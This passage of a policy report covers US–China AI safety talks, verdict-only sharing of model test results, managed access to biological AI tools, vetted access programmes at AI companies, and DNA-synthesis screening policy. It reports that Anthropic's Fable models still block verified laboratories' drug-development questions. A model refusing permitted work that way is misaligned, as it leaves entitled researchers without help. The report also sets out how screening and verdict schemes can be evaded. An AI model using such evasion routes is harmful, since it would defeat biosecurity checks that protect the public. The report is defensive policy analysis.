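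After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement gives away almost nothing because neither side has to show the other any technology, but this also makes it hard for either to check that the other is keeping its word.

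Chinese officials have presented the talks as part of a wider effort. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted to keep talking with the United States but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, asked for broader cooperation in science and technology. American officials who worry about leaks would probably find that request harder to accept than a hotline.

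Unofficial talks have continued alongside the official ones, letting scientists and former officials try out ideas without committing a government. Western and Chinese academics at a meeting in Venice had suggested verification as a subject for joint research before Bucknall and colleagues rated it. In October 2026 specialists met at the Brookings Institution in Washington to discuss how the official dialogue could work in practice, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial participants can leak knowledge too, and a company researcher may know more worth extracting than a diplomat does. In 2024 Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams published a guide to what such groups can discuss without giving away sensitive information, including each country's experience of regulating AI.

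### Do safety talks help a rival extract knowledge?

Opponents of cooperation can argue that a country behind in AI has an obvious reason to ask the leader how it tests its models. Answers that are harmless individually may be harmful when combined. Fuhrmann found that civil nuclear aid was linked to weapons programmes even when it consisted of ordinary training, so exchanges described as safety work could also be dangerous. The Chinese government can also get knowledge from private researchers and companies, which makes it hard to confine what they learn to defensive work.

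Some supporters of the talks have inadvertently strengthened this argument. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If American negotiators can learn this from their Chinese counterparts, the Chinese can presumably learn something similar from them. Even if both sides reveal the same amount, the country with more to hide may lose more.

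The case for talks is that refusing them would not keep most knowledge of AI safety and testing from China. Researchers publish a lot of AI safety work, including many tests, and Chinese laboratories have skilled testers. A rule for reporting incidents would teach them very little, though a private set of test questions about biological weapons might teach them much more. The two governments can hold talks without exchanging such questions.

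Refusing to cooperate also leaves some dangers that neither country can control alone. Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. A lead helps American defenders find and repair flaws sooner, but it does not improve the safeguards on a Chinese model that criminals can already download. Only the model's developer or the Chinese government can do much to improve the safeguards on the next one.

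It is unclear how much the talks will reduce those dangers. Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Shortly before the World Internet Conference in November, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). It tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips later that month. Talks that produce only general statements leak little, but they don't protect anyone. The present evidence favours starting with incident warnings and shared definitions, which could be useful at small risk, and leaving joint tests of biological or hacking ability to close allies.

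### Sharing a verdict instead of a test

Two rivals could avoid exchanging tests by reporting only whether a model passed an agreed threshold. Suppose states A and B choose a harmless laboratory task and set the threshold at raising a novice's chance of success by ten percentage points. Each state tests its own models in secret and tells the other only whether each model reached the threshold.

| What A tells B | What B learns | What B must take on trust |
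|---|---|---|
| The test, the method and the model's answers | What A's experts worry about, how they draw out a model's ability, and what the model can do | That A chose its most capable model |
| A score | How capable the model is and, over time, how fast A is improving | The same, and that A tested the model properly and gave the true score |
| "Above" or "below" | Which side of the line the model is on | The same as for a score, with less detail to check for inconsistencies |

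The verdict therefore protects A's knowledge by making B rely more on A's honesty and skill. In an invented example, 30 of 100 models like A's are above the line. A's test identifies 24 of them but misses 6, because the testers failed to draw out the models' full ability. It never wrongly places a model above the line. If A reports honestly, B will hear "below" 76 times, and 6 of those reports will be wrong. An honest verdict is therefore quite informative, because hearing "below" lowers B's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 8%.

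If A conceals a quarter of the dangerous models it identifies, B will receive 82 reports of "below", of which 12 (15%) will be wrong. If A conceals all of them, every report will be "below" and B will learn nothing from the reports.

A report of "above" is easier to believe, though A might bluff to frighten B. It also reveals more, because B learns that a model above the threshold is possible, that A has one and that it may be worth stealing. A therefore has the strongest reason to lie when its model is above the threshold, which is also when B most needs the truth.

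Verdicts can also reveal more than the two states intended. If B can keep choosing new thresholds for the same model, it can work out the model's score on a 100-point scale from seven verdicts, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix one threshold and allow only one report for each model.

Both states also need to know what happens after a report of "above". In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued in November 2026 that the US–China dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Without a duty to add safeguards or delay release, B would learn of a danger that A had not promised to reduce.

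Verification could replace some of the trust. Before the test, A could publish a code calculated from the model's weights, as Anthropic does with details of unrepaired flaws, and later prove that it had not swapped the model. A and B could also run B's questions on A's model inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the verdict, so that B would not have to rely on A's test and neither would see the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private, but rivals would need much stronger assurance that neither had built in a hidden way to see the other's secrets.

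Neither method would show that A had submitted its most capable model. To know that, B would need to check how much computing power A had used for training and whether the submitted model accounted for it. Methods for checking this are still at an early stage.

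## Screening users, orders and results

A sealed computer that releases only a verdict screens information just as it is about to leave. Partners can also screen earlier. OpenAI screens users by asking biologists where they work and what they plan to do before it gives them fuller access to its models. A company that makes DNA to order can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous germs. Microsoft screened results when it let only vetted readers see the sensitive parts of a 2025 study.

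Checking users can keep out a stranger with a false name, but it won't stop an approved scientist who later decides to do harm. Checking orders might stop that scientist, because a request for dangerous material looks suspicious whoever sends it.

### Matching the check to the tool

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that developers ask more of users when a model could do more harm. Their framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January, has four risk levels. Developers assign a model to a level by considering how someone could misuse it, using a list that covers eight types of tool. A model can rank higher if it was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs very unlike anything in nature, or makes predictions that hold for many kinds of organism.

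| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many kinds of life, without laboratory tests of its results | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus common in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
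| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and from new laboratory results | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

The rules are one level looser for a model that runs on the host's servers, because the host can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting also helps honest users who lack powerful computers or programming skills. Google DeepMind already does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

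Carter and Butchello suggest ways to verify each kind of user, with each step adding to the one before:

- For an identified, legitimate user, the host checks an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group.
- For a user with a reason to need the model, the host also makes a call or checks a government identity document. It then looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
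- For a user with a specific project, the host also reads the grant documents, confirms that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

The lightest of these checks takes minutes and mainly deters casual users and automated programs. The strictest is much harder to pass with a false story, but it needs trained staff, and university laboratories that build models seldom have any to spare. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host models and vet users for many developers. But a platform run by the US government might put off foreign scientists. One interviewee also warned that some researchers would hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

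Scientists also have career reasons to release everything. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, says these committees have only recently begun to reward open software. Most would give much less credit for a model that only approved people can use. Funders could change this more easily than developers, for instance by making managed access a condition of a grant.

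The framework draws on interviews, six case studies and a workshop, so it reflects expert opinion about what should work. Nobody has yet measured how many dangerous users such checks would stop.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now offer their own versions for biology. OpenAI has several overlapping programmes. Anthropic verifies scientists but still keeps its Fable models from doing professional biology.

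| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | General models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | At launch, selected US business customers | A specialised model for life sciences |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of biodefence tools; selected US government and allied partners | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI sponsoring the developers' access |
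| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| Anthropic, team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or non-profit laboratories, who can add their staff | Opus-class models for biology and chemistry |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the most detailed public terms. An applicant must prove its identity and describe a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours.

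These terms leave much of the screening to the customer. OpenAI checks a university, and the university has to watch its own scientists. This is sensible, since a laboratory knows its staff far better than a software company does, but the system then depends on the least careful customer. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems in April, even though Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself. The 24-hour rule would at least help OpenAI close an account quickly.

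OpenAI first offered its specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to a small group of selected business customers through a trusted access programme, as Axios reported in April in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The first partners included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. In May the company added the biodefence programme, which Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, described as a way to help outside developers build tools for pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give defenders a meaningful advantage. Anthropic uses the same reasoning for Glasswing, but biological defenders can't send a fix to every user overnight as software defenders can.

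Another OpenAI page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with good purposes. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory can pass a verification check and get a team account, yet Fable will still block that laboratory's questions about drug development. The check only determines who qualifies for the plan, so a verified vaccine researcher faces the same block as an anonymous member of the public until Anthropic opens its planned access for biologists.

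Even verified users shouldn't get answers to everything. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a test of 542 questions that biologists wrote by hand. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, because the information is too dangerous. It should refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for verified researchers. The test counts unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers, so a company can't get a good result just by making its model refuse more.

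Filters that judge each request are particularly weak in biology, where nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that developers should rely more on checking users. It proposes a three-tier system modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Its argument is a good reason to add checks on users, but a much weaker reason to drop filters, which can still recognise an undisguised request for something known to be dangerous.

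### How suppliers check DNA orders

Scientists often order genes online from companies that make DNA, and some laboratories now have a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the spot. Both the companies and the machines turn a sequence file into physical material, so this step is a useful place for a check. Pathogen sequences that are already public can't be withdrawn, but a supplier can still refuse to make the DNA.

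At policy level, the process has four steps:

1. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
2. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, the supplier checks that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.
4. The supplier fills the order, or refuses it and reports any suspicion that remains.

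*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that recent British, American, industry and international standards agree on the main points. (Nucleic acids are DNA and a related molecule, RNA.) Every customer should prove their identity, but only those who order sequences of concern should have to justify the order. Most honest customers therefore notice little. Suppliers' checks on sensitive orders can be stricter than anything in Carter and Butchello's framework, since they often include signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The stricter checks make sense because the customer receives physical material and not just a prediction.

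Companies started screening orders though no law required it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the change from voluntary practice to government action. One early warning came in 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later promoted common rules for its members, but for decades no authority could enforce them.

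### How the American rules changed

The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It then made screening a condition of research funding.

| Date | What the government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen | First stage due in April 2025, a stricter one in October 2026 |
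| May 2025 | Ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days | Left the 2024 rules in doubt |
| November 2026 | Issued a new national policy, 15 months late | Phases in over 340 days, to October 2027 |

The May 2025 instruction was part of the executive order that also led to the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that President Trump signed the order only nine days after the first stage of the 2024 rules was due to start. For the next eighteen months, suppliers did not know which rules they would have to meet.

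The new policy again applies to people who receive federal money for life sciences research. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen their orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that the software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

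The largest improvement is probably in testing. Under the older rules, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run realistic tests on suppliers and their software. The software's operators will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a report won't depend only on a supplier that may not want to lose a customer.

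Buyers have strong reasons to comply. They can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding for a violation, and one researcher's mistake can count against a whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the design workable, but points out that NIST is required to carry out its duties only if it has the money.

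Other specialists reacted similarly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, cites Drew Endy of Stanford University, who saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough funding for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder and expected it to create much more work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall, who had criticised the July research policy much more harshly, considered DNA screening necessary but wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

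### Which screening is still voluntary

The American policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. *A risk-based framework* estimates that they do about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI reports that major American DNA companies support a law requiring screening across the whole market. They have a commercial interest in such a law, because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the expense.

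Congress has not yet passed such a law. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprinted a June appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included scientists, security specialists and former White House officials. Members of both parties have backed a Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027. A law would be harder to reverse than the current policy, which a future president could revise alone.

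Rules abroad vary widely. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* sorts jurisdictions into those with binding policies, those relying on guidance or voluntary standards, and those with no explicit framework. It counts the United States among the adopters. Britain published guidance in October 2024 for every supplier and user in the country. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes this guidance as saying that suppliers should verify identity for each order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Suppliers may also need proof that the customer has legal permission to hold the sequence. ISO 20688-2, an international standard from 2024, also sets out requirements, but no country has to adopt it. The European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

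Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since a foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities would have to meet them. This is plausible for large exporters, but the rules would give a company that sells only in its own country no reason to change.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and also paid for Carter and Butchello's study. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would meet both targets. They also want honest customers to face little cost or delay, and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are weakest. Withholding that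 information limits how much the public can learn about whether screening works.

### Releasing part of a study to checked readers

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft researchers tested how well DNA screening copes with sequences designed by AI. Suppliers needed the findings to improve their software, but the team concluded that some of the data and tools could also help someone evade screening. They published the paper but released that material separately, in tiers, through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), so that readers could learn the findings without receiving everything needed to repeat the study.

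Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed small international organisation that was considering a very similar scheme. It would grant access to different tiers after checking the reader's identity, whether they had a link to the life sciences and whether they had a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. Each reader would sign an agreement whose terms depended on the tier. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay legal fees for work on the agreements and export controls.

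In 2012 the bird flu papers came out in full partly because nobody could run such a scheme. IBBIS later ran one, but its task was easier because most people who urgently need the withheld material probably work on DNA screening, and there are few enough of them to check one by one. The flu papers mattered to health officials and virologists in dozens of countries, some of which had supplied the viruses. A scheme that works for a small technical audience could still be too slow for findings that every outbreak laboratory wants.

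Journals are another obstacle because most require scientists to share their data and tools openly. Several organisations told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with publishers over what to release. One participant in their project suggested that journals should run or support managed access. This would let reviewers and later scientists check a result even when the public cannot, although a signed agreement cannot physically stop an approved reader from passing on a copy.

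### Analysing data without taking it away

A secure research environment removes most of that risk because the user never receives a copy of the data. The user applies with a project, logs in to a computer system that holds the data, and runs an analysis there. A person or program checks every table, graph or file before it can leave. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY, which holds English patient records, and All of Us, an NIH collection of Americans' health data, as precedents for their Biosecurity Data Levels.

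Checking results is harder in biology than in medicine. A privacy checker can use fairly simple rules to avoid identifying patients, such as refusing to release figures about very small groups. A biosecurity checker needs enough expertise to judge what a result means, because an average over thousands of viruses may be harmless while a single sentence about one of them may be the most valuable thing in the collection. The checker also has to keep track of what each user has already taken out, since several harmless results can be dangerous when combined.

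AI models make this worse. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described a biological AI model as a condensed form of its training data. If so, a user who trains a model inside the environment and leaves with its weights also takes much of the data. The operator can keep the model inside and let people send it questions, but must then monitor the questions as well. Carter and Butchello suggest similar protected hosting for dangerous models, so that approved users can work with the weights but not export them.

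Secure environments suit slow, planned research best. A team that wants to combine two data collections needs both in the same place, and an outside scientist who doubts a result has to apply for access before checking it. The operators also become targets, because one break-in could expose data that would otherwise be spread across many laboratories.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Even an accurate check refuses far more honest people than dangerous ones, because dangerous applicants are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a biological AI model and 10 of them are malicious. A check that catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones would refuse 9 malicious people and about 200 honest ones.

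| Applicants | Total | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest | 9,990 | About 200 | About 9,790 |

The check has cut the number of malicious users by 90%. But only 9 of the 209 people it refused (about 4%) were malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is malicious. If a company reported every refused applicant to the police, most of the people it reported would be innocent scientists.

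Allowing appeals would help honest applicants but weaken security. If reviewers overturned 90% of the wrongful refusals but also accepted 10% of the appeals from malicious applicants, about 180 more honest people would get in and 20 would stay out. The expected number of malicious users would rise from 1 to 1.9.

Whether 200 refusals are justified depends on the model. If it would raise each malicious user's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point, stopping nine of them prevents 0.09 attacks on average. That easily justifies delaying 200 projects if the attack could start a pandemic, but probably not if it would harm a few people and the projects include urgent vaccine work. Carter and Butchello's four levels follow the same logic, reserving the most burdensome checks for the few models that could do the most damage.

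The refusals would also fall unevenly. Suppose 8,000 of the honest applicants work at well-known institutions and face a 1% refusal rate, while the other 1,990 work at small or new ones and face a 6% rate. The check would refuse 80 people from the first group and about 119 from the second, so the overall rate would still be 2%. A company that published only the overall rate would hide the sixfold difference.

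Such a bias is likely, because researchers at rich universities can most easily show publications, grants and official email addresses. Carter and Butchello's interviewees were particularly concerned about scientists in poorer countries, who may also be the first to encounter a new disease. They recommended flexible criteria and human judgement instead of purely automatic checks. OpenAI's requirement for a named official who watches for insider threats would be routine for a large drug company but difficult for a clinic with six staff. Free hosted access would offset some of the disadvantage, but only for people who pass the checks.

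### Partners with valid credentials

The 90% in the example depends on malicious applicants looking different from honest ones. Someone who works for a government institute may have real publications, a real grant and a director who will confirm the project. If 5 of the 10 malicious applicants were in this position and the check caught none of them, it would stop only 4.5 on average and let 5.5 through. It would still refuse just as many honest applicants.

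More documents would not solve this, because the state can supply genuine ones. The host would have to consider what the institution's government could demand from it, as Anthropic does when it asks whether anyone could compel a cyber customer to hand over access. That leads back to choosing between countries, the blunt approach NIH took with its health databases. Checks on DNA orders also do little to stop a state that can make its own DNA. A secure research environment works better because it limits what a partner can take away, whatever its intentions, though a skilled team can learn a lot from the results it is allowed to keep.

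None of these checks can withdraw a model or data set that is already public. Carter and Butchello therefore advise developers to decide on the risk level and form of access before training a model, while they can still choose its training data and whether to build it for hosted use.
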